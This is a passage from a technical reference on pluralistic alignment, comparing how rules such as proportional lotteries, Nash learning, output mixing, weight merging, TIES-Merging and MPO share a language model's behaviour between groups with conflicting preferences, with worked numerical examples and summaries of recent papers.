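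Baharav and colleagues tested the rules on randomly generated items, using voters' vectors from three real datasets: the Moral Machine, kidney allocation and donated-food delivery. The rules barely differed at first, because the voters' vectors mostly pointed in similar directions. The arithmetic and angular means were at most about 1° apart in all three datasets. To increase disagreement, the researchers then kept only the two features that spread the voters out most. The table shows how often the worst-served voter agreed with the result, as a multiple of that voter's proportional share, so a value below 1 means the rule broke the guarantee.

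| Dataset | Voters | Arithmetic, all features | Angular, all features | Arithmetic, two features | Angular, two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food donations | 19 | 11 | 11 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Kidneys | 404 | 134 | 135 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Moral Machine | 137 | 111 | 111 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

The angular mean met the guarantee throughout, but the guarantee is weak for single voters. One voter in 404 has a proportional share of 0.25%, so a multiple of 3.3 means the voter agrees with fewer than 1% of the rankings. The theorem also treats voters as one type only if their vectors are identical, so a fifth of the population with slightly different vectors gets only the tiny individual guarantees. A rule that ranks items one at a time, and lowers the weight of voters who have already got their way, reached multiples between 5.7 and 76 on the two-feature data. A developer can't write that rule as one fixed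 scoring vector, so requiring a single vector means giving up those higher multiples.

With two vectors, the angular mean lies on the arc between them, at a point set by the weights. Spherical interpolation, a common alternative to plain averaging when developers merge models, uses the same formula. However, the theorem is about linear ranking rules, where the angle between two vectors determines how often they agree, so it does not show that spherical merging gives groups proportional shares. In a neural network, the parameters work through many nonlinear layers, and no such formula connects the angle between two task vectors to the models' answers. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether merged networks meet a proportional floor.

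### Shares without group labels

The lottery and the weighted Nash rule both require knowing who belongs to which group. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to do without these group labels, using only the share of people who prefer each answer in each pair. They sort people by their favourite answer and require the model to give each favourite a probability of at least some fraction of its supporters' share of the population, a condition they call population-proportional alignment. The random-dictator lottery satisfies it perfectly, with a fraction of 1.

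Pairwise data don't contain enough information to run that lottery. Suppose half the population ranks three answers p, q, r and the other half r, q, p. Every comparison is then an even split. The data would be identical if half ranked them q, p, r and the other half r, p, q. But nobody in the first population likes q best, while half of the second does.

The data do limit how many people can have p as their favourite. Those people choose p in every comparison, so their share of the population can't exceed p's lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues give each answer a probability proportional to this limit. In the worked example, the limits are 0.8 for a, 0.2 for b and 0.2 for c. Although c beats b easily, it wins only 20% of comparisons with a. The policy therefore answers a 67% of the time and b and c 17% each, which gives utilities of (0.78, 0.23). Answers a and b each get 83% of the probability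 that exactly proportional shares would give them. Nobody ranks c first, but it still gets some probability because the data are consistent with 20% of people doing so.

The rule also limits manipulation. A group that makes up a fraction w of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting, which is 60% for a group of 20%. This limit is loose in general, but in this example B can't get b above 20%.

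Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The worst-served group's favourite got 49% of its proportional probability, while both RLHF and Nash learning gave some groups' favourites no probability. The rule's picks were less popular than RLHF's, winning 60% of comparisons against a film chosen at random, compared with 78%. The results for a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, were less clear. When groups wanted different styles of answer, the worst-served group got 50% of its proportional probability, against 38% under DPO. When they wanted different levels of expertise, the figures were 14% and 13%. GPT-4.1 classified the answers by group in both cases, and its mistakes may hide part of the effect. A more basic limitation is that the criterion counts only favourites, so a model that always gave the compromise c would score 0, even though B gets more from c than from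 the lottery.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping several weighted reward models instead of looking for a single policy. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that prefer the first equals the fraction of annotators who do. In the example, A's reward model with weight 0.8 and B's with weight 0.2 are together perfectly calibrated. The paper proves that the number of reward models needed depends on the error the developer accepts, not on the number of annotators. Halving the permitted average squared error roughly doubles the number needed.

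Their training method adds one reward model at a time, fitting each to the disagreement that the earlier ones fail to explain. It needs several annotators per comparison but no information about who they are. On four datasets, two to four reward models built on Llama-3-8B matched the annotators' splits better than any single deterministic reward model could. This is a weak comparison because a single deterministic model predicts a unanimous vote on every pair. Calibration on pairs also does not resolve the earlier ambiguity. The same set of reward models would fit both populations with rankings of p, q and r, so the set can give weight to a viewpoint that nobody holds.

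Halpern and colleagues suggest tuning a policy to each reward model, then drawing one at random according to the weights, letting each user choose one, or showing several answers together. In the example, the random draw is the random-dictator lottery again. It is the only one of the three options that divides a single answer's probability between the groups.

### Lotteries that follow the majority

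Nash learning from human feedback also sometimes produces random policies, which can make it look proportional. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the chance that a random person prefers the first. It can represent a cycle, where most people prefer p to q, q to r and r to p. No reward model can do that, because it gives each answer a single score.

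*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that the equilibrium policy of Nash learning is a maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s, if indifferent people choose at random. When one answer beats each of the others in a majority vote, the maximal lottery always picks it. Otherwise, the lottery randomises among the leading answers.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tuned Gemma 2 2B on artificial votes about colours, using Nash learning and RLHF. When the voters were split equally between three rankings that together formed a cycle, the model tuned with Nash learning named each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on one colour arbitrarily. In another test, three voters in five ranked blue first, red second and green third, and the other two ranked red first, green second and blue last. The Nash learning model nearly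 always answered blue. The RLHF model nearly always answered red, which had the higher Borda score. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count this against RLHF, since a majority wanted blue. But red was everyone's first or second choice, and the minority does much better with it.

Even when a maximal lottery randomises, its probabilities depend on the margins of the majority votes and don't follow group sizes. Suppose 40% of people rank the answers p, q, r, another 35% rank them q, r, p, and 25% rank them r, p, q. The maximal lottery gives p 50% of the time, q 20% and r 30%, so the smallest group's favourite comes up more often than the middle group's.

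A clear majority still takes everything, as group A does in the worked example. Kim and colleagues note that with only two answers, even a bare majority is enough. They also prove that no rule can always pick the answer that beats all others and still guarantee every group's favourite some fraction of its share. Their method has a setting that moves gradually from one aim to the other, so the developer has to decide how much weight to give the majority.

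### Inconsistent answers and unwelcome views

Proportional rules usually need some randomness on a single prompt. In the example, no fixed answer meets both floors, since a gives B nothing and c leaves A at 0.70. A user who asks the same question twice gets two different answers 32% of the time under the lottery and 44% under the weighted Nash policy, though the weighted Nash policy's answers, a and c, are closer together. Feffer and colleagues report an old complaint that random dictatorship leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn, which is hard to defend for major decisions.

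One fix is to make the draw once per user, which gives each user consistent answers but leaves a fifth of A's members with a model that suits B. Spreading the shares over different prompts seems better. If many prompts resemble the one in the example, the model can answer a on a fixed third of them and c on the rest, so repeating a question never changes the answer. The groups then average (0.80, 0.27). The angular mean also works this way, since it always ranks the same items in the same order but favors different groups on different items.

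Aziz and colleagues recommend mixing for frequent decisions with low stakes. That would include tone, answer length and the choice of examples, but not a question about a drug dose, where good answers to other users don't make up for a bad one. Showing several views together can help with contested questions, though it makes answers longer.

A more serious objection is that some views should get no share. If 5% of annotators want the model to help with fraud, proportionality seems to require helping with fraud 5% of the time. Halpern and colleagues show how to drop extreme reward models from a calibrated set. They score each model by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator, remove those that score much higher than the lowest possible score, and prove that this worsens calibration by only a limited amount.

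This test doesn't distinguish harmful views from unusual ones. In the worked example, the groups rank the three answers in opposite orders, so A's reward model disagrees with a random annotator 20% of the time and B's 80%. If the developer removes every reward model whose disagreement rate is more than three times the lowest, B's is removed, and the minority that the method was meant to represent gets no share.

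Excluding certain answers is safer than excluding people. The developer first decides which answers the model may never give, regardless of how many people want them, and then shares out the rest. If b were ruled out, B's members would still count, but their best remaining option would be c. The lottery would then choose answer a 80% of the time and c 20%, and B's utility would fall from 0.20 to 0.08. The weighted Nash policy would stay at (0.80, 0.27) because it never used b.

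## Which rule a merged model implements

Under ideal conditions, a model merged with coefficient λ follows the averaging rule, with λ as group A's weight and 1 − λ as group B's. Real merges seldom meet all of those conditions. When one fails, some feature of the training acts as a weight, such as the strength of each group's KL penalty or the learning rate its developer happened to use. The calculations and small examples for groups A and B below are this reference's own.

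### Mixing the models' outputs

The derivation is easiest for output mixing, which averages log-probabilities instead of parameters. With r_A for the score that A's reward model gives each answer, the formula for A's best KL-penalised policy becomes, in logarithms,

log π_A = log π₀ + r_A/β − constant

and the formula for B is the same with r_B. Multiplying the first by λ and the second by 1 − λ and adding them gives

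λ log π_A + (1 − λ) log π_B = log π₀ + (λr_A + (1 − λ)r_B)/β − constant

The right-hand side is the logarithm of the best KL-penalised policy for the combined reward λr_A + (1 − λ)r_B. A developer can therefore obtain the policy that training on the weighted sum would have produced by averaging the two models' log-probabilities and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. This requires no further training and no access to the reward models.

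Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) call the method multi-objective decoding in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* and derive similar formulas for a family of other penalties. They also prove that no method can work from the tuned models alone if the penalty is missing or of the wrong kind. In the worked example, without a penalty, A's model always answers a and B's always answers b, so neither model provides evidence that c is a compromise.

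With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the three answers equal probability, A's model answers c about 5% of the time and B's about 0.2%. Each gives the other group's favourite less than 0.01% of the time. Output mixing with equal weights answers c 45% of the time and a and b 27% each, so its most common answer is one that both models rarely give. Groups A and B get 0.59 and 0.45. With population weights (λ = 0.8), the mixture answers a 83% of the time and c nearly all the rest, which gives the groups 0.95 and 0.07. Averaging without a penalty gives them 1 and 0, so mixing with population weights implements the same rule, with the result shifted slightly by the reference model.

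The derivation assumes that both groups' models started from the same reference model and used the same β. If the β values differ, the rewards enter the sum as r_A/β_A and r_B/β_B, and the effective weights are proportional to λ/β_A and (1 − λ)/β_B. For example, if A's model was trained with β = 0.1 and B's with β = 0.2, an equal mixture gives A two thirds of the weight, and the result moves from (0.59, 0.45) to (0.84, 0.19). Doubling the scale of a group's reward model has the same effect as halving its β, so output mixing has the same problem with units as the averaging rule.

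Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, finds the same hidden weight in a different setting, where several models are repeatedly retuned while observing one another. Each incurs a KL penalty for departing from a log-average of the models it observes. If each also judges answers against a fixed standard, they all converge on the answer with the highest weighted sum of rewards, where each model's weight is its influence in the network divided by its β. In a test with three language models and three rated attributes of answers, the models reached the answer given by this formula, whether one model's extra weight came from a lower β or from more attention.

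If the models judge answers against one another's current behaviour, the resulting rule is no longer the sum of rewards. In Vojnović's example, one model with a quarter of the influence strongly prefers one answer, by a reward gap of 6, while two others with the remaining influence mildly prefer another, by a gap of 1. The strong preference wins under the fixed standard, since 0.25 × 6 is greater than 0.75 × 1. It loses under mutual comparison, where no preference can count for more than a win with probability 1. Repeated retuning differs from a single merge, but in both, developers can change the rule or its weights through training settings that look purely technical.

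In practice, tuning also doesn't fully reach the best policy. Shi and colleagues show that if every log-probability is within L of its ideal value, the mixture's penalised reward is at most 2e^C × L below the best achievable, where C limits how far the models have moved from the reference. The guarantee is useful for light tuning but weakens exponentially as the models move further from the reference.

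The derivation averages the log-probabilities of complete answers, but a language model writes one token at a time, and in practice the developer mixes the probabilities of each next token. Suppose both groups' models open with "It depends" 10% of the time and "The answer is" the other 90%. After the second opening, A's model says yes 99% of the time and B's says no 99% of the time. Mixing whole answers with equal weights would raise "It depends" to 36%, because it is the only reply that is reasonably likely under both models. Token-by-token mixing leaves it at 10%, because the models' probabilities differ only after the opening. The method can therefore miss a compromise that the weighted sum favours. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working at the token level may reduce quality.

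### From outputs to parameters

Weight merging gives the same result as output mixing if the network's raw scores for answers change in a straight line as its parameters move from one model to the other. Write g(t) for one such score, with t = 0 at B's model and t = 1 at A's. If g is straight, its value at λ is exactly λg(1) + (1 − λ)g(0). If g bends, the two differ by roughly

½ × λ(1 − λ) × g″

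where g″ measures the bend. The error is largest for an even merge, and it quadruples when the distance between the models doubles. Rame and colleagues prove a general version in the appendix to rewarded soups: merging parameters approximates averaging predictions, with an error that grows with the square of the distance.

Shi and colleagues describe one case where merging matches output mixing exactly and one where the match fails completely. If tuning changed only a final linear layer, the scores are linear in the parameters that differ, so merging is the same as output mixing. The match can fail when the models differ in an attention layer, which uses the product of two matrices, Q and K, to compute how much each token should draw on the others. Reversing the sign of both matrices leaves the product, and so the model's behaviour, unchanged. But an even average of the original and reversed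 models sets both matrices to zero. The merged layer then weights all tokens equally, and the merged model can be useless even though the two original models behave identically. Tuning from a shared starting point makes such a reversal unlikely, though it doesn't rule out milder versions.

They also prove that, with a KL penalty, in some cases no value of λ produces the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards. Even where a suitable λ exists, it may differ from the weight the developer intends. The proof constructs such cases but does not show how common they are.

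Which rule a merge follows hardly matters when the models are close together. The next table compares output mixing with a lottery that picks A's tuned model 80% of the time and B's 20%. Each cell gives A's utility, then B's.

| KL penalty β | Output mixing, λ = 0.8 | Lottery between the tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.74, 0.29 | 0.71, 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.95, 0.07 | 0.79, 0.21 |

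With a strong penalty, both tuned models stay near the reference, and averaging and the lottery give nearly the same result. With a weak penalty, the results differ, and B gets three times as much from the lottery as from averaging. But a weak penalty also lets the models move far apart, and merging them then no longer resembles mixing their outputs. The theory is therefore most reliable where the choice between these rules matters least, and a developer who merges strongly opposed models has to measure what each group gets.

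Shi and colleagues tuned Meta's open model LLaMA2-7B separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, then compared two ways of combining the three resulting models, output mixing and merging. With equal weights, output mixing scored 12.8% higher overall than merging. It also did better than merging for each pair of objectives, but training directly on the weighted sum of the objectives balanced harmlessness and humour better than output mixing did.

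A harder test used weights outside the range from 0 to 1. With weights of 5 on the first model and −4 on the second, output mixing still produced fluent text, while the merged model repeated a single word. The fluent text was very harmful because the negative weight was on the model whose objective was safety. We can't assume that scores change linearly with the weights when a merge goes that far beyond the original models.

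These experiments concern qualities of an answer rather than groups of people, and the evidence for the reported gain is incomplete. A policy can score higher simply by moving further from the reference model. Shi and colleagues could not measure that distance for their method, because it picks the top token at every step and so yields no probabilities to compare. They argue from sample answers that the models stayed close. Output mixing also takes more compute than running a single model, since every group's model must run each time the system answers.

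### Curvature as a hidden weight

Output mixing is only one way to idealise a merge. Another looks at how quickly each group's utility falls as the parameters move away from that group's best model. Let a single number θ stand for the whole network. A's best model is at θ = 0 and B's at θ = 1, and the utilities are

U_A = 1 − 4θ²  and  U_B = 1 − (1 − θ)²

The factor of 4 is A's curvature, and B's is 1. A therefore loses four times as much as B for the same step away from its own best model. The table shows where each rule would put θ, with equal weights and fallbacks of 0 for the Nash rule.

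| Choice of θ | θ | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging rule | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Nash bargaining rule | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Max-min rule | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Plain average of the two models | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

The plain average doesn't match any of the three rules. It leaves A worse off than any of them would, and maximizing a weighted sum of utilities would produce it only if B's utility had four times the weight of A's. Still, it is Pareto-optimal, as is every θ between 0 and 1.

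Rame and colleagues derive the correction in the same appendix. When each group's reward is quadratic with a single curvature, as here, the best coefficient for each model is proportional to the group's weight times its curvature. To weight the two groups equally, λ, the coefficient on A's model, should therefore be 0.8 rather than the intended weight of 0.5.

The plain average can be interpreted as a bargain with an odd fallback, in which each group gets the other group's model if they fail to agree. A's fallback reward is then −3 and B's is 0. At θ = 0.5, A gains 3 out of a possible 4 and B gains 0.75 out of a possible 1. Both get 75% of their maximum gain, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and with equal weights this point also maximises the Nash product of gains. The same result holds for any pair of quadratic rewards if the choice is limited to merged models, because the trade-off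 is symmetric once the developer rescales each group's possible gain to 1. An even merge of two fully optimised models therefore behaves like a scale-invariant bargain, in which A gets no extra weight for having four times as much to lose.

The KL penalty explains why this differs from the earlier result, where the scale of the rewards mattered. For a lightly tuned model near the reference, the reward is roughly linear in the parameters, and nearly all the curvature of the training objective comes from the penalty. If β is the same for both groups, so is the curvature, and λ works as a weight on the rewards. If B's β is twice as large, B's objective has twice the curvature and B gets half the weight it should, as in output mixing. If tuning goes far enough for the curvature of the groups' rewards to dominate, λ no longer works as a weight on the rewards.

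A real network has billions of parameters, and the two groups may be sensitive to different ones. No single λ can then be right for every parameter. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, give the exact answer for linear regression, where one set of coefficients must predict outcomes for two groups. The best shared coefficients are a weighted average of the two groups' own, but the weights are matrices that also depend on how much each feature varies within each group. Even when both groups count equally, averaging their best predictors may not minimise the total error.

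Take two features and suppose the first varies more in group A, with a mean square of 4 against 1 in group B, and the second does the opposite. With equal concern, the best shared model takes 80% of its first coefficient from A's model and 20% from B's, and reverses those proportions for the second. A merge with one λ can't do both. Rame and colleagues bound the resulting loss for quadratic rewards. With equal weights, and if each group would lose the same amount Δ from being served by the other's model, the best merge falls short of the best possible average by at most

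(Δ/4) × ((M − 1)/(M + 1))²

where M is the largest ratio between the groups' curvatures for any one parameter. This is 9% of Δ for M = 4, which the two-feature example reaches if the groups' coefficients differ by the same amount on both features. It is 17% for M = 10 and can never exceed 25%. The formula assumes quadratic rewards, so it doesn't cover networks whose behaviour breaks down between the two models.

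A merge can barely lower total utility and still move a lot of it between groups. In the one-number example, going from θ = 0.20 to θ = 0.25 lowers the sum of utilities by about 0.01, but A loses 0.09 and B gains 0.08. Fallah and colleagues show why this is typical. Near the best point for a weighted sum, the groups' gains and losses cancel in the total to a first approximation, while each group's own utility still changes in proportion to the error. A benchmark that reports only the combined reward could therefore give two merges nearly the same score when one is much worse for a minority.

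### Longer task vectors and elected signs

The two models can differ because their developers trained them differently, as well as because their groups wanted different things. *DisTaC* (Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues, 2025) tuned CLIP, a model that links images and text, on eight image-recognition tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate made the task vectors five to seven times as long.

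When two groups' task vectors are merged, the model moves mostly in the direction of the longer one. Yoshida and colleagues assume that the two vectors are at right angles, which is roughly what researchers observe for models tuned on different tasks. If one is five times as long as the other, the cosine between their sum and the longer vector is 0.98, where 1 means the same direction, and the cosine between their sum and the shorter vector is 0.20.

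This can overturn the weights a developer intended. Suppose the developer of the worked example merges with λ = 0.8 for A, but B's task vector is five times as long as it would have been with A's training settings, because of its learning rate. If the models' scores are linear in their parameters, this is the same as dividing B's β by five. The effective weights are then 0.8 for A and 0.2 × 5 = 1 for B, or 44% and 56%. With β = 0.1 for A, the result changes from (0.95, 0.07) to (0.33, 0.70), so B gets most of what it wants with only 20% of the population.

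A group's task vector may also be long because the starting model served that group badly and had to change a lot. Shortening it to match the others would then remove part of a legitimate correction. Before rescaling the vectors, a developer needs to know whether their lengths differ because of the groups' preferences or the training settings. The simplest way to find out is to train every group's model with the same settings.

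DisTaC is meant to correct for differences in training settings. It rescales a task vector to a chosen length, then trains the rescaled model on unlabeled examples to reproduce the original model's predictions. Yoshida and colleagues found that shortening the longer vector worked better than stretching the shorter one. When one of the eight models had been trained with the higher learning rate, the accuracy of a merge that used tuned task-vector coefficients fell from 70.4% to 63.6%, and DisTaC restored it to 70.0%. The experiments used classification tasks with correct answers, so they show that length matters but not how much it would vary between groups with opposed values.

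TIES-Merging, a popular alternative to plain averaging, lost more accuracy in the same test, dropping from 74.0% to 59.1%. DisTaC restored it to 73.1%. The way TIES-Merging works may explain the drop. It first discards the smallest changes in each task vector. Then, for every parameter, it adds up the positive and negative changes separately, keeps the sign with the larger total, and averages only the changes with that sign.

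Suppose three groups' models change a parameter by +0.3, +0.3 and −0.5. A plain average would be about +0.03, close to no change. TIES-Merging compares the positive total, 0.6, with the negative total, 0.5, chooses the positive sign, and sets the change to +0.3, discarding the third group's update. If the third group's change had been −0.7, the result would have been −0.7, and the other two groups' updates would have been discarded. The procedure is a winner-take-all vote on each parameter, weighted by the size of each group's change. With only two groups, the larger change wins whenever the signs differ, so the group with the longer task vector wins most disagreements.

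TIES-Merging applies a winner-takes-all rule to each parameter, but one group doesn't necessarily win every disputed answer. Each group may win some parameters, and no one knows how this affects the merged model's behaviour. The procedure does break the link with the weighted sum of rewards, because the derivation for output mixing requires opposing changes to cancel in proportion to their weights, and TIES-Merging is designed to prevent that cancellation.

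### Testing the floor

Even if a merge doesn't follow a known rule, it might still guarantee each group a minimum. Rame and colleagues base rewarded soups on such a guarantee, which they call linear mode connectivity and treat as a working hypothesis. For every group k and every set of merge coefficients,

reward of the merged model for k ≥ weighted average of the separate models' rewards for k

with the merge coefficients as the weights. If the coefficients equal the groups' population shares, the right-hand side is what group k would get from a lottery between the tuned models. A merge that satisfied the hypothesis would then be at least as good for everybody as the random-dictator lottery, without any randomness in the choice of model. It would also meet the proportional floor (measured against each group's tuned model), as long as no model gives a group negative utility.

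The worked example shows that this can't hold in general for a merge that acts like output mixing. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.8, the floors are 0.79 for A and 0.21 for B. Output mixing gives A 0.95 but B only 0.07, a third of its floor. B also falls short at equal weights (λ = 0.5), where the floors are 0.49 and 0.51 and the groups get 0.59 and 0.45. Here B falls short because the mixture often gives the compromise c, which is worth less to B than to A. A stronger penalty shrinks the shortfall, to only about 0.01 at β = 1 and λ = 0.8.

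A single policy could meet both floors at λ = 0.8, as the weighted Nash policy does with (0.80, 0.27). Output mixing does not meet both because it maximises a weighted sum, which sets no floor. Merging cannot both guarantee the floors and implement the averaging rule when values conflict strongly.

Rame and colleagues found that their merged models scored above the floor, and they still got good results when they doubled the number of training steps on two tasks. But most of their rewards overlapped, and they acknowledge that merging is likely to do worse when rewards are fully opposed. They suggest that opposed rewards push the models further apart, which may break the connection between the models, and that the curvatures of these rewards tend to differ more, which loosens the bound given above.

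Merging models tuned on unrelated tasks can fail badly. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) tuned eight copies of each of several language models, one on each of eight standard language tests, then merged the copies. When they merged the Qwen2.5-14B copies by plain averaging, accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell only from 97.1% to 95.1%. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another when a pronoun is replaced, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 12.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

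The model tuned for that test has a weight of one eighth in the parameter average, so it contributes 10.6 points to the floor. The merged model's 12.7% is above the floor only if the other seven models average less than about 2.5% on the test. They could conceivably score that low by answering in the wrong format, but the supposed guarantee would then be of little use.

Cao and colleagues also merged 25 random groups of eight adapters (small sets of added parameters) trained on other tasks. In two thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its original performance. Only one group kept every task within 10% of its original performance. The choice of tasks significantly affected the losses, but the choice of merging method did not.

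They then merged models in pairs and looked for measurements that could predict the damage. Neither the share of parameters that the two models had changed in opposite directions (sign conflicts) nor the angle between the task vectors predicted it significantly under any of the five merging methods. The distance between the models' hidden states, the internal signals that a network computes from its input, did predict it for four of the five. There were only 28 pairs, all from one small model, so a weak effect of sign conflicts could have gone undetected. The result still counts against the idea behind TIES-Merging, that sign conflicts measure how much two groups disagree.

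Cao and colleagues support the finding with a theorem. Let Δ now stand for the largest distance between the hidden states of any two of the models, averaged over inputs as a root mean square. For at least one of the original models, the mean squared distance to the merged model's hidden states is then at least

Δ²/4

The lower bound holds because, if two points are Δ apart, no third point can be closer than Δ/2 to both. The theorem also assumes linear mode connectivity, meaning here that every weighted average of the models has the same low training loss. This assumption matters for the upper bound, which shows that some merge keeps the worst squared distance just under Δ²/2. The lower bound applies without it to any single model, including one trained from scratch to serve everybody, so the limit comes from using one model rather than from merging.

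The bound also applies to internal signals, not utility. Two groups' models could have distant hidden states even when one answer would suit both groups, or have similar hidden states and still disagree on an important question. The tasks in the study had correct answers, so a model that fails them is simply worse. When groups have opposed values, a merged model can still write fluently while one group's utility falls below its floor, and a general measure of quality would not detect this.

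### The conditions for each rule

The next table gives the rule for two groups under each set of assumptions. The first three rows are mathematical results for idealised models, so a developer should treat them as predictions to check against each group's reward model.

| Conditions | What the merge does |
|---|---|
| Same reference model and same β, both models near their penalised optimum, scores nearly linear in the parameters | Maximises the weighted sum of rewards minus the KL penalty, with weights λ and 1 − λ |
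| As above, but with different β | Maximises a weighted sum with weights proportional to λ/β_A and (1 − λ)/β_B |
| Models fully optimised for quadratic rewards, one curvature per group | Maximises a weighted sum with each group's coefficient divided by its curvature; at λ = 0.5, also a bargain in which each group's fallback is the other's model |
| TIES-Merging with opposing changes | Keeps the larger change for each parameter; no known welfare rule |
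| Models far apart, with incompatible hidden states | No known rule, and no reliable floor for any group |

Merging is usually described as a kind of averaging, which is right for the first row. In the second and third rows the merge is still a weighted sum, but the weights aren't the ones the developer entered. The max-min rule doesn't appear in any row, because merging doesn't involve checking which group is worst served. In the one-number example, a coefficient of two thirds on A's model gives the max-min point, but a developer would have to score the merged models for both groups to find it.

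## Setting merge coefficients by another rule

A developer who measures how well a merge serves each group can adjust λ in response. In the ideal case, merging acts like output mixing, and both groups' models share a reference model and a β. Max-min and Nash bargaining then each correspond to some value of λ, so the developer can apply either rule by finding its value, without a new kind of merge.

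### The λ behind each rule

With a KL penalty, the max-min rule looks for the policy with the highest value of the smaller group utility minus β × KL. As in the MaxMin-RLHF training loop, this amounts to maximising a weighted sum against an opponent who chooses the weights:

max over π of min over λ of [λU_A(π) + (1 − λ)U_B(π) − β × KL(π, π₀)]

For a fixed λ, the bracket is concave in the policy, and for a fixed policy it is a straight line in λ. Under these conditions, a minimax theorem allows the max and the min to change places without affecting the answer:

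min over λ of max over π of [λU_A(π) + (1 − λ)U_B(π) − β × KL(π, π₀)]

The inner step is now ordinary training on a weighted sum, and output mixing can reproduce its result from the tuned models. The max-min policy is therefore the best policy for a weighted sum of utilities. Its weights are those for which the best policy's penalised sum is lowest.

In the worked example, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each answer equally often, the best penalised sum is 0.709 at λ = 0.8 and 0.520 at λ = 0.5. Its minimum is 0.518, at λ of about 0.477, where each group's utility is roughly 0.52. The two utilities are equal there because the slope of the best penalised sum with respect to λ is A's utility minus B's, which is zero at the minimum.

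For the Nash rule, take the logarithm of the product, which is w_A ln(U_A − d_A) + w_B ln(U_B − d_B). A small change in A's utility alters the first term by w_A/(U_A − d_A) times that change, and likewise for B. At the optimum, no available change makes the total positive, so the same policy also maximises a weighted sum of utilities in which

weight of group i is proportional to wᵢ / (Uᵢ − dᵢ)

A group's weight is its population weight divided by its gain over the fallback, so a group that has gained little counts for more. With population weights and no KL penalty, the Nash policy gives A a gain of 0.80 and B a gain of 0.27. The weights are then 0.8/0.80 = 1 for A and 0.2/0.27 = 0.75 for B, so λ is 4/7, the value at which the averaging rule switches between answers a and c.

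That coincidence causes a difficulty. At λ = 4/7, a and c have the same weighted sum, so the weights don't determine how often the model should give each. With equal group weights, the unpenalised Nash and max-min policies even share the same λ, 6/13, although they give the groups different utilities. Holding the policy near the reference model removes the ties, because each λ then has a single best policy. The table shows the results when all the policies are ones that output mixing can reach at β = 0.1. (The Nash rows assume a limit on the KL divergence instead of a penalty, for the reason given in the case for Nash bargaining.)

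| Rule | λ on A's model | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, population weights | 0.800 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Nash, population weights | 0.581 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| Averaging, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Nash, equal weights | 0.483 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Max-min | 0.477 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The coefficient λ can also be chosen to meet proportional floors, which are what each group would get from a lottery between the two tuned models. Output mixing at λ = 0.8 left B far below its floor. At λ = 0.6 the groups get 0.81 and 0.24, which meets their floors of 0.79 and 0.21.

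In this ideal case, the rules differ only in who sets λ and how. Under averaging, the developer sets it in advance, based on how much they think each group should count. Under the other rules, λ depends on the groups' resulting utilities, so the developer has to try a value, measure the utilities and adjust. For the Nash rule, the developer could start with an even mix, compute new weights from the groups' gains, and repeat. In the example, this overshoots further every time, so each adjustment should go only part of the way toward the new weights.

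Setting λ by measured outcomes also corrects for hidden weights. If B's model had been trained with β = 0.2 while A's kept 0.1, an even mix would favour A heavily. But a developer who adjusted λ until both groups did equally well would set it to about 0.31, and each group would still get 0.52.

### MPO: searching with the tuned models alone

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, turn the exchange of max and min into an algorithm. MPO (mixing preference optimisation) applies output mixing to one tuned model per preference. If the developer already has weights in mind, there is nothing to search for. For max-min, MPO chooses the λ that minimises the average over prompts of log Z(λ), where for two groups

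Z(λ) = sum over all answers of π_A(answer)^λ × π_B(answer)^(1 − λ)

Z is 1 if the two models behave identically and falls as they overlap less. The search runs as follows:

1. Start with equal weights on all the models.
2. Draw a prompt and have the reference model write a batch of answers to it.
3. Compute how probable each tuned model makes those answers, and use the results to estimate how log Z changes with each weight.
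4. Multiply each weight by a factor that lowers log Z, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
5. Repeat, and use the average of the weights over all rounds.

Step 4 raises the weight of the model that assigns the lowest probability to the mixture's answers. The procedure uses no reward model, because the ratio of a tuned policy's probabilities to the reference model's gives the policy's reward, up to a constant.

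Wang and colleagues normalise each reward before taking the minimum, so a reward that is lower than the others for every answer can't decide the outcome alone. The constant they subtract is the group's best achievable penalised score, which leaves −β × KL(π, π_k) for each group, where π_k is the model tuned for that group. MPO therefore picks the policy whose distance from the furthest tuned model is smallest, which minimises the largest regret of any group instead of maximising the lowest utility.

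The distinction hardly matters for A and B, since each can get almost 1 from its own model, but it matters a great deal for C, which can't get more than 0.1 from any answer. At the mixture that suits A and B, C falls short of its penalised best by about 0.01, while A and B each fall short of theirs by about 0.37, so MPO gives C no weight. Regret's drawback also applies here, since a policy can stay close to a group's own tuned model and still serve the group badly.

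The normalisation removes a reward model's arbitrary zero point but not its scale. When B's model has β = 0.2 and A's has 0.1, MPO gives A 0.68 and B 0.36, because B's model is less extreme and closer to all the others. A developer using MPO has to train every group's model with the same β, and even then a group whose annotators choose more consistently will have more influence on the result.

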